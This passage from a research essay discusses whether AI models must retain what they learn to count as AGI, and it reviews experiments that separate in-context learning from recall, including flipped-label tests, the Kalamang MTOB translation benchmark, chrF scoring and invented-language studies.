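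A narrower dispute is whether learning has to change a model's weights. Transformer describes learning as updating the weights, and concludes that Claude, which relies on notes, can't really learn from its mistakes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. On that view, changing the weights matters only as a way to gain a skill, which fits the position of Morris and colleagues that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do.

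A definition of AGI can require retention without requiring changed weights. The usual objection to relying on notes instead is that they don't work well enough. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can compress a long session into a summary to make room in the context. Patel reports in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that afterwards it often undoes an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. This is a reason to expect a system with notes to do badly on a test of retention, but not a reason to fail one that does well.

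Another argument against requiring retention comes from anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person cannot form new lasting memories. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes what happens to a language model at the end of a conversation as a computational form of this condition. People still regard someone who develops amnesia as intelligent. If a person can be generally intelligent without forming new lasting memories, it seems inconsistent to require a machine to form them.

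The amnesia argument is a good reason to leave retention out of a definition of intelligence, but not out of one based on the full range of human abilities. Someone with amnesia may reason as well as anybody else and still be unable to hold a job that depends on remembering what happened last week. Hendrycks and colleagues ask a machine to match a well-educated adult across a list of abilities, so they can include retention without implying that people with amnesia lack intelligence. This distinction answers the argument better than pointing out that the person learned for decades before the illness, since a model also keeps what it acquired in training. The amnesia argument does not apply to learning from explanation within a conversation.

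Some people agree that AGI should require learning but think in-context learning already meets the requirement. Amodei told Patel that in-context learning is similar to the learning people do on the job, but "a little weaker" and more short-term. He said a context of a million tokens can correspond to days of human learning.

One objection is that in-context learning may not reach far enough beyond what the model already knows. The discussion below *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* compares it to choosing among a set of hypotheses. If the right hypothesis is far outside the set, a longer context will not help. A model already knows about cards, suits and points, so the rules of Corvo are probably within its reach, while the ideas of a new science might not be. Testers can find this limit only by using sufficiently unfamiliar material.

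The other objection is that context windows are too short to support much continual learning. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* makes this objection but adds that windows have been growing 30-fold per year. Patel disagreed about the growth when he interviewed Amodei, saying that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had since stayed in roughly the same range. He also said that people find models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem that companies can reduce by training models on longer contexts.

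Transformer reported context windows of one to two million tokens for early 2026, which doesn't quite fit either description of the growth. Those windows are 8 to 16 times longer than 128,000 tokens, so growth had not stopped. But at 30-fold per year, 128,000 tokens would have grown to more than 100 million in two years. What a current window offers is therefore closer to Amodei's "days of human learning" than to the six months that a new editor needs.

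In-context learning may satisfy a requirement that AGI be able to learn, or to learn from explanation, depending on how models perform in tests. It cannot by itself satisfy a requirement that AGI retain what it learns. Infinite Faculty notes that models can often learn a new task well in context, but that researchers have no general method for making that knowledge available outside that context.

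Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they think a machine should not have to do more than an individual person, who makes mistakes and can't do everything. They say that industry leaders, with profit in mind, demand "instant learning", perfect reliability and revolutionary discoveries, which no one requires of individual people. In their view, speed and efficiency may result from general intelligence but do not define it.

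Chen and colleagues' argument conflicts directly with Chollet, who defines intelligence by efficiency. It is a fair answer to anyone who demands instant learning, but Patel's complaint is that a model doesn't improve over six months as an ordinary editor does. According to Johnson, their evidence includes adequate conversation, olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving. A system could achieve all of this without learning anything after training. Their argument is therefore a reason not to require very fast learning, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement that a system learn at a human pace and retain what it learns.

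### The laboratories' predictions

If a company built a model that learned on the job as people do, the choice of definition would matter less, because that model would meet all of the requirements. Some people at Anthropic, which would profit from such a model, have predicted that this will happen soon. Transformer reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei thought there was a good chance that it would be solved within the next year or two, but that AI could have most of its economic effect without it.

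Patel was less optimistic. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In December he added that some company would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario AI 2027, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that he puts even odds on AGI by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to take over much of AI research before they can learn as people do, and then to speed up the search for a way to give AI that ability. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build one that has it. Kokotajlo answered in December that the system would only have to make ordinary research much faster. If it did, 5 to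 15 years of remaining work might take one to three.

By the middle of 2026, Douglas's prediction had not come true. In late May, Infinite Faculty reported a growing sense that continual learning is one of the largest gaps between people and AI. Combining existing methods, such as notes, retrieval and further training, might be enough to close the gap, or something more fundamental might have to change. The later experiment in which a model edited its own weights did not close it, since the gains did not accumulate. This evidence does not show what the companies have working internally, and Amodei's two years run until early 2028.

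People also mean different things by "solved". Amodei counts longer contexts among the possible solutions. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has a much stricter standard, which a product with a very long context might not meet. He told Transformer that a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb the result without overwriting what it already knew.

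Patel's question about video editors is easier to check. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029, and called this guess closer to 50/50.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer retrains its model every night on that day's conversations. A user explains Corvo on Monday, and on Tuesday the model can play it without the rules in its context. Kokotajlo's scenario includes a similar stage, in which the company fine-tunes its model weekly and later daily, partly on data from real work. He calls this a "janky unprincipled solution". In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom imagines Anthropic training a new model each month on successful Claude Code sessions. nathom grants that this might produce very powerful coding agents but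 denies that it would be continual learning.

If the system is the whole service, including the nightly training, then the nightly model learned Corvo overnight. If the system is only one fixed set of weights, Monday's model retained nothing and Tuesday's is a different model. Counting the whole service seems fairer, since a person's learning may also involve a slow stage. Infinite Faculty describes a theory in which the brain's hippocampus stores a memory quickly and its cortex learns it gradually afterwards.

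But the developer's staff can't help with the learning. If engineers notice that users are asking about Corvo and write ten thousand practice games, the skill comes from the data they supplied, which is what Chollet objected to. Kokotajlo suggests that AI agents could eventually do the engineers' work themselves. Commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he imagines a large group of agents that notices it lacks a skill, builds practice tasks and updates its own models. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies it could still learn many jobs faster than people do. He adds that it couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. It would have similar trouble with Corvo if one user had explained the game once and nobody else had ever played it.

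Nightly retraining also makes it hard to learn things that are true for only one user. Two families may play Corvo by different house rules, and a model whose weights are shared by all users needs to identify which family it is playing with. Updating the weights separately for each user would avoid this, but Infinite Faculty lists that among the steps that are expensive or technically difficult.

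The nightly service therefore meets a requirement to learn from explanation and retain what it learns if it acquires Corvo from the user's one explanation, without the staff doing any work on the game. A tester could check this by inventing a task, teaching it to the service on Monday and testing the service on it in a new conversation on Tuesday. The result would apply only to Tuesday's model. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after its release. Earlier tests for AGI may no longer be valid for such a model either.

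Suppose instead that a model learns perfectly within a session and then forgets everything. It could read the rules of Corvo and play without a mistake, but it would need the rules again the next day. This model would meet a requirement for learning, including learning from explanation, but fail one for retention. It could do very well on Chollet's measure, but Hendrycks and colleagues would give it no points for long-term memory storage.

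The forgetting matters more when the model is harder to teach again. A user can paste in the rules of Corvo each time, but nobody has a text that contains six months of an editor's corrections. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz asks what would happen to anything a model learned on the fly when it resets every two months. Even a two-month session would be shorter than the time Patel's new editor needed to become good at the job.

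Forgetting also prevents one skill from helping with the next. Infinite Faculty gives the example of a mathematician who, having learned hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster and may come to understand the earlier ones better. This is a reason to care about retention even when teaching takes little effort. A model that forgets starts every session with only what it learned in training, so it can never learn anything that takes more than one session.

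## Checking that a model has learned and not recalled

A prompt can improve a model's answers without teaching it anything. Suppose a user gives a model twenty film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and the model then marks a new one correctly. The model could probably judge reviews already and may have needed the examples only to see what the user wanted, though it may have learned from them how to judge a review. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which the examples only show the model which of its existing skills to use, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new link between inputs and answers from the examples.

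Learning a new task and recalling a familiar one raise a test score in the same way, but only learning counts towards a requirement that AGI acquire new skills. To separate the two, researchers began by altering the examples given to the model.

### Experiments with wrong and meaningless labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested models on prompts whose examples had random labels instead of correct ones. A model that was learning the task from these examples should have done badly. The paper covers six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. The models did clearly better with correctly labelled examples than with none, but random labels lowered their scores by only 0 to 5 points. With every label wrong, GPT-J still kept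 97% of the improvement it got from examples on multiple-choice questions, though its performance on classification fell by nearly 10%.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually reduced scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. So the examples helped mostly by showing the model what the texts and answers looked like. The examples in GPT-3's last-word test, described earlier, helped in the same way.

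Random labels don't teach a rule, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels instead, so that every positive review in the examples was labelled "negative". It still marked the test answers against the correct labels, so a model that had learned the flipped rule would score below 50%. Averaged over six datasets, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Flipping all its answers would have given 9.7%, so it mostly followed the new rule. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing.

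Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of Google's PaLM was close to chance with 8 or 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion. The finding that labels hardly matter therefore does not hold for all language models.

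Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets, using the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families of models.

| Labels in the examples | What a good score requires | Result with larger models and more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition, learning or both | Best overall |
| Random | Recognition | Roughly flat |
| Arbitrary numbers, with no instructions | Learning | Rose steeply |

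The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after seeing eight randomly labelled examples, so even small models can recognise a task. When the labels were arbitrary numbers, which a model has to learn from the examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to score as well as they did with correct labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognising a task and learning a new one compete during training, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

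The models in these experiments had very little to learn, though. A model had to notice that the reviews differed in sentiment, which it already understood, and then find out whether 0 or 1 meant positive. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might do this by mapping the examples back to concepts from its training, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Corvo requires more, because a player has to combine several rules and apply them to new cards.

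### Tests with more to learn

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, gave a model something larger to learn and could calculate how far recall would get it. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on numbers instead of text. It had only 9.5 million weights. For each prompt they drew a hidden rule made of 20 random numbers, w₁ to w₂₀. An input was another 20 numbers, and the right answer was

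w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

The model saw example inputs with their answers and had to predict the answer for a new input. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best statistical method for this problem, reaches zero error after 20 examples.

The model was trained on 32 million hidden rules. If it had simply used the one closest to the new rule, its error would have been about 0.2. Garg and colleagues then trained a model on only 10,000 rules, where using the closest one would have given an error of about 0.5, and it performed about as well as the first model. It must therefore have learned a method for working out the hidden numbers from the examples.

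This is strong evidence that a transformer with fixed weights can learn something new from its context. But the model had already trained for half a million steps on this kind of problem. Garg and colleagues also trained models on other kinds of rules, such as decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an answer. Each model could learn a new rule of the kind it had trained on.

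de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, put the question to language models on a much larger scale. De Wynter argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, but that experiments have to show how well it works. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* covers four models and nine families of tasks with exact rules, such as matching a pattern or solving a maze. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

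Accuracy rose steadily with more examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. The models reached about 94% on pattern matching but had trouble with mazes and a reversal task. Peak accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%, and simple older machine learning methods beat the models' average on about half the tasks. Accuracy also fell when the test questions differed in type from the examples, most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which get the model to write out its reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning has a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

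De Wynter found that when the prompt contained enough examples, replacing the task description with meaningless words made no difference to accuracy. This makes it riskier to test learning from explanation by giving a model rules and sample rounds together. The same problem arises with grammar books, as mentioned earlier.

De Wynter's study first appeared in September 2025, and the experiments with labels are years older. Their scores are a poor guide to the reasoning models of late 2026, which may do much better on mazes and reversals. Testers can still use the same designs on new models.

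### Inference over tasks seen in training

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model uses its context to infer which of the patterns from its training, called concepts, applies. A short biography, for instance, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out which concept the document follows, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it infers that names go with nationalities and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

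Written as a sum, the model's prediction is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

The model averages the answers that different concepts would give, giving more weight to concepts that fit the prompt better. Suppose it starts with two equally probable concepts, and each example is twice as likely under the right one. After ten examples, the right concept is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as the other, so the other hardly affects the answer. Xie and colleagues prove that such a model approaches the best possible predictions as examples accumulate, if the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough from the rest.

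The proof assumes that the model acquired the right concept in training. Otherwise that concept starts with a probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. The models could learn in context from prompts based on those concepts, but failed when the prompts were based on five new ones.

If language models work this way, they meet a learning requirement only for tasks within reach of their training. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) also concludes from a theoretical model that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. But choosing among known possibilities can still be learning. Statisticians call it learning when someone fits a straight line to data, which means choosing one slope out of infinitely many. Garg's transformer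 also chose its 20 numbers from an unlimited range.

A model may also be able to combine concepts. Xie and colleagues suggest that it could handle a new pairing of familiar content and familiar grammar. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that examples and instructions help a model retrieve tasks it knows and compose them into more complex ones. Corvo is such a combination, since games where the high card wins, games where the low card wins and exceptions for one rank are all familiar. A model that plays Corvo well has learned a new game, but this doesn't show that it could learn a game with no familiar parts.

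The range of a model's training affects how well it learns new tasks in context. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) cites findings that in-context learning fails when a model cannot retrieve a relevant type of task, and that training on more varied tasks helps with unfamiliar ones. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that training data with more weight on rare cases helps a model select the right task but makes it generalise worse when the data is limited.

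Researchers also dispute whether language models follow this kind of inference at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that these models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, this means that a learner imagining further examples cannot expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction, because it should already have made any change it could expect.

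### An update equivalent to a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change of weights would have. This is relevant because people who deny that in-context learning is learning often point out that the weights stay fixed. A transformer processes text in a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer first mixes information from the context into a list of numbers that represents the current token. A second layer then multiplies that list by a table of weights.

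Let a be the list of numbers without the context and a′ the list with it. The second layer normally computes Wa′. To get the same result from a alone, the weights would have to change by an amount ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The equation is easy to check with single numbers. Suppose W is 2, a is 3, and the context raises a to 6. The output with the context is 2 × 6 = 12. A weight of 4 would give the same output without the context, so the context has the effect of adding 2 to the weight.

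Dherin and colleagues tested a more general version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear functions like Garg's. The outputs of its blocks matched to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned a model on the examples from its prompt. The resulting weight changes reduced its error in much the same way as the calculated ones and went in a similar direction.

The calculated weight update is a different calculation that would give the same answer, and no computer actually carries it out. This equivalence weakens the argument that a model isn't learning from its context because its weights stay fixed. Anyone who would accept the changed weights as learning needs another reason to reject a context that has the same effect.

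But the result does not show that a model has learned anything. The formula works for any prompt, including one that only brings out a skill the model already has, and it works even for an untrained network with random weights. The required change also depends on the token the model is processing, so a single change of weights can only approximate the effect of the context. That effect disappears when the context does, so the formula does not support a claim that a model retains what it was taught.

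### Checks for a tester

Because both theories allow for recall as well as learning, a tester has to design the test so that recall leads to wrong answers. Each of the five checks below catches a different way of doing well without learning.

Testers can guard against contamination, which is the presence of test material, or something close to it, in a model's training data, by inventing the material. A model cannot recall a game that nobody had written about before its training ended. Renaming the parts of a familiar game is not enough, because a model that knows chess can still use that knowledge when the pieces have new names. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) uses randomly sampled languages for its problems, which makes them less likely to match something well known. Testers should also keep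 the material private, since later models may train on anything they publish.

To check for recall, the same model should also answer the same questions without the rules in its context, as in the benchmark CL-bench. Min's experiment suggests adding another run with the rules of a different game, written in the same format. If the model also scores higher in this run than it does without any rules, some of the improvement came from the format and not from the rules.

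One way to check that a model has learned a rule is to make the rule conflict with common knowledge. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives the example of a prompt with the sums 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, followed by 8 + 3. A model that uses ordinary arithmetic will answer 11, while one that has picked up the altered rule will answer 12.

In Corvo, a model that ignores the rules and always names the higher card as the winner will still be right whenever the turned-up card is black and there are no sevens or ties. The tester should therefore give a separate score for the rounds where Corvo and an ordinary high-card game have different winners.

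A model that fails this check may have understood the rule but answered from what it had learned earlier. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes a test in which the prompt stated that an invented person, Cxx1h, lived in Kjheergg. Before fine-tuning, the model was almost certain of the right answer when asked where Cxx1h lived. After fine-tuning, it gave Kjheergg a probability of only 16% and gave 64% to another city that it had stored in its weights.

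Jerry Wei and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of PaLM were better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise reports that models usually do significantly worse with flipped labels. When using flipped labels, the tester should say clearly that the strange rule applies, and should not rely on this check alone.

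The tester can vary the surface form of the task by rewording the rules, reordering them, or replacing the cards with numbered tiles and the colours with sounds. A model that has learned the rules should do about equally well each time. In Xie's experiments, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points, so a single version of a prompt can make a model look much better or worse than it is.

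A tester can ask the model to use the same rule in a different way. After teaching it the card game Corvo, the tester can say that one player laid a 10, the other laid a 4, and the 4 scored, then ask for the colour of the turned-up card. The answer is red. The tester can also ask the model to find a mistake in a scored game or choose a card from a hand. If the model can name the winner of a round but can't do any of these tasks, it may have learned a narrow procedure for one type of question.

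### Two models with different starting points

Suppose a tester gives two models 100 open-ended questions about an invented game, first without the rules and then with them. Each model's gain is its score with the rules minus its score without them.

| | Untaught | Taught | Gain | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 62% | 7 points | 45 points | 16% |
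| Model B | 1% | 40% | 39 points | 99 points | 39% |

A is the better choice for someone who wants the most correct answers. But it could already answer 55 of the questions without the rules, and gained only 7 with them. B gained 39, so it learned more from the rules even though its final score is 22 points lower. With 100 questions, A's gain could also be due to chance. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of A's gain, a measure of random variation, is about 7 points, as large as the gain. B's gain is nearly eight times its standard error.

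A's high untaught score also makes its gain look smaller than B's because A could gain at most 45 points. If A had gained the same share of its missing points as B did, it would have gained about 18 points, less than half of B's 39. A model that started at 95% could gain no more than 5 points however well it learned. A small gain from a high starting score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn.

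The last column of the table only partly corrects for this, because the questions that A missed at first may also be the hardest to learn. Comparing the models on questions that neither could answer untaught would be fairer, and there must be at least 44 of these here. Changing the game so that A's prior knowledge gives it wrong answers would be better still, because it would lower A's untaught score and leave more room for a gain.

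B's score of 1% also needs checking, because B may have known more than that but not understood what form the answers should take. In that case, the rulebook helped partly by showing the form. If B scored 25% with the rules of a different game in the same format, only 15 of the 39 points it gained would be due to the rules of this game, which is still more than A's 7.

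## Teaching a language from a book

An adult learning a language without a teacher can study a grammar book, look up words in a dictionary and work through sample sentences. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned this into a test for language models called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). The model gets the study materials in its context and then translates between English and a language it has hardly seen in training. The test is closer to human study than learning a card game with three rules is, because the model has to find and combine information from a long text.

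The language is Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian Papua. It has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, according to a Google report quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. But the linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of it in 2022, which provides enough material to teach a model a language it probably doesn't know.

Visser's book has about 500 pages and includes more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations. MTOB adds a bilingual word list and 375 more pairs of sentences. *Cartridges* (2025) describes shorter extracts that the benchmark's creators also made for their experiments. One has about 50,000 tokens and contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the word list. Another has about 100,000 tokens and contains the chapters the creators considered most important for translation.

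Tanzer's team compared the models with a person who spoke no Kalamang and had the same materials. The models clearly learned something but did not match the person, according to *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026). *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses in the comparison. Each direction of translation had only 50 short, easy test sentences, and the person may have learned from those sentences during the test.

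### How chrF scores a translation

MTOB uses a measure called chrF, which compares a translation with a reference translation by counting the runs of characters they share. It counts single characters, pairs, triples and so on up to runs of six. Precision, P, is the share of the runs in the model's translation that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that the model produced. After averaging each over the six lengths, the score out of 100 is

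chrF = 100 × (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* gives the usual value of β as 2, which makes recall count for more than precision.

A model therefore gets partial credit for a word with the wrong ending, but it can also get a high score for a bad translation. Suppose the reference is "the dog ate the fish" and the model writes "the fish ate the dog". Ignoring spaces, the two sentences share all 16 single letters, 14 of 15 pairs, 12 of 14 triples, 10 of 13 runs of four, 7 of 12 runs of five and 4 of 11 runs of six. These average 75%, so the translation scores 75 even though it reverses the meaning. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words, to take some account of word order, but it gives this translation 78.

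### Scores from later models

When Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, it claimed that the model learned to translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Petty and colleagues conclude from the results that Gemini still fell short of the human. Aycock and colleagues also object to Google's evaluation because the person who rated the translations was not fluent in Kalamang and rated their own translations as well as the model's.

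Other companies then began to report MTOB scores as evidence that their models could use long contexts. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), Qwen-Long scored 16.6 chrF for translation into Kalamang with no materials, 48.5 with half the book and 45.9 with the whole book. A model can therefore score about 16 with almost no knowledge of a language.

Meta's *Llama 4* page reports that its Maverick model scored 54.0 for translation into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with the whole book. For translation from Kalamang, the scores were 46.4 and 46.7. Neither model translated into Kalamang better with more of the book. The extra chapters may have contained little that helps with translation, or the models may have had trouble using such a long text.

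No developer seems to have published an MTOB score for a leading model of late 2026. A new score would also be harder to interpret than the early ones, because the model may have trained on Kalamang data. *MiniMax-01* suggests that competing models probably had, since they scored higher than MiniMax's own model when none of them was given the book, but this is only a competitor's guess.

### Explanations or example sentences

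A model that translates Kalamang after reading the book may have learned from the book's explanations, its example sentences or both. To find out which, Aycock and colleagues separated the translated examples and word pairs from the explanations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model, on 100 sentences and scored its translations with chrF++.

| Material in the context | Approximate tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
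|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, the model did as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, adding the explanations raised its score by 3.6 points. The researchers also tried arranging the examples more clearly and including glosses, which label the parts of each word. In "the dog ate the fish", for instance, the Kalamang word *sor=at* has the gloss "fish=OBJ", because *at* marks the object. With these glossed examples, the model scored 33.7, only 0.7 points below its score with the whole book.

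The explanations raised the model's scores by 11.6 and 14.8 points when it had nothing else. But they also quote some Kalamang, and a plain word list raised the scores more. Across prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained, though a comparison of so few prompts could miss a small effect.

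A much simpler system came close to these results without the book's explanations. The researchers fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion weights on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse when translating into English.

The study also tested Nepali and Guarani, languages Gemini already had some ability in. The prompts made little difference for Nepali. For translation into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no materials, 25.8 with a grammar book's examples and 19.3 with its explanations, so the explanations made the translations worse.

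Translation may be a poor test of grammatical knowledge, so Aycock and colleagues added two other tasks in Kalamang. In one, Gemini had to tell a real sentence from a copy with some or all of its words out of order. It scored up to 18 percentage points higher with the examples alone than with the explanations alone. In the other, it had to gloss a sentence. It labelled 45.4% of word parts correctly with the examples, 21.0% with the explanations and 40.1% with the whole book.

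Models did best on both tasks when given the examples together with a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order, from a linguistic database. Adding the list to the examples raised scores by up to 3 points on the first task and 0.7 on the second, glossing. Aycock and colleagues take this as a sign that models can use grammatical knowledge when it is in a suitable form. The evidence is weak because the glossing test had only 447 words, and 0.7 points amounts to a few labels.

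These results mean that a good MTOB score is not enough to meet a definition of AGI that requires learning from explanation. Gemini learned something about Kalamang from its context, but mostly from sentences and vocabulary rather than explanations. A person can use both, and *Speaking of Language* (2026) argues that we should expect models to learn from explicit explanations of a language and apply them to new examples, since people often do.

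The results do not show that language models in general cannot learn from explanation. Aycock and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Unlike later reasoning models, neither works through a problem at length before answering. The translation scores also depend mostly on using the right words, which favours materials that supply words. Visser wrote her grammar to describe Kalamang to linguists, so a textbook for learners might have worked better. The study also did not test a person given only the explanations, who might have struggled too.

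The "examples" part of the experiment also contained some explanation, because it included a word list, which gives the meaning of each word, and glosses, which show what the endings do. The experiment is therefore evidence about long descriptions of grammar, not about everything that a teacher might explain.

### Invented languages

Petty and colleagues tested whether models can apply grammatical rules without any sample translations. They generated pairs of invented languages from rules that describe both languages at once. In an illustration with real languages, one rule is

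verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩.

The left side of the rule gives the English word order, and the right side gives the Japanese order. Other rules pair "the box" with *hako wo* and "open" with *akemasu*. Together, the rules translate "I open the box" as *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. In the experiment, a model received the rules for two invented languages and a sentence to translate. Because the rules determine the correct translation, the researchers could count an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. They found that measures based on overlapping text made the models look much more accurate than they were.

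GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Their accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, which Petty and colleagues consider the size needed to model a human language. It also fell when sentences were longer than about 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference, but GPT-5 had more trouble when verbs in the new language had endings that the original language lacked. GPT-5 translated no sentences exactly when the new language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks.

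GPT-5's most common mistakes included choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting words. Since each pair of words counts as a rule, a larger grammar also has a longer word list. GPT-5 could therefore apply grammar it had only read about, but became unreliable when it had to keep track of a lot of material. These results are better evidence of learning from explanation than those from MTOB. But the rules had none of the ambiguity of a real grammar book, and Petty and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on one part of the task.

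Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, used something closer to a real book. They point out that the grammar of Kalamang is freely available online, where developers may collect it for training, so they invented a language called Camlang. Each of its features occurs in some human language, but as far as they know, no human language combines them all. They wrote a grammar book with sample sentences and a dictionary, then translated questions into Camlang from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Models already do well on these questions in English, so a low score in Camlang mostly reflects difficulty with the language.

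GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions correctly in English and 47% in Camlang. The lowest score among the other models in Camlang was 21%, about what guessing would produce on questions with five options, the usual number in CommonsenseQA. A human participant with the same grammar book and dictionary scored 87%. People who checked the models' reasoning found that most correct answers came from matching individual words without working out the grammar. GPT-5 did follow some of the grammar rules, and its reasoning was more often incomplete than wrong.

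The 40-point difference suggests that GPT-5 learned much less from the book than the person did. But Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary, the test set is small, and the human score comes from one participant. Neither their study nor the one by Petty and colleagues tested a leading model newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It is therefore unknown how well the leading models of late 2026 can learn a language from a grammar book.

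New tests could use existing invented languages, but models may already know some of them. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects translations for 21 such languages, including Esperanto. Models did better on the languages that take their vocabulary from natural ones. A test of learning should therefore use invented words as well as invented grammar, so that the model can't guess what the words mean.

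### Linguistics-olympiad puzzles

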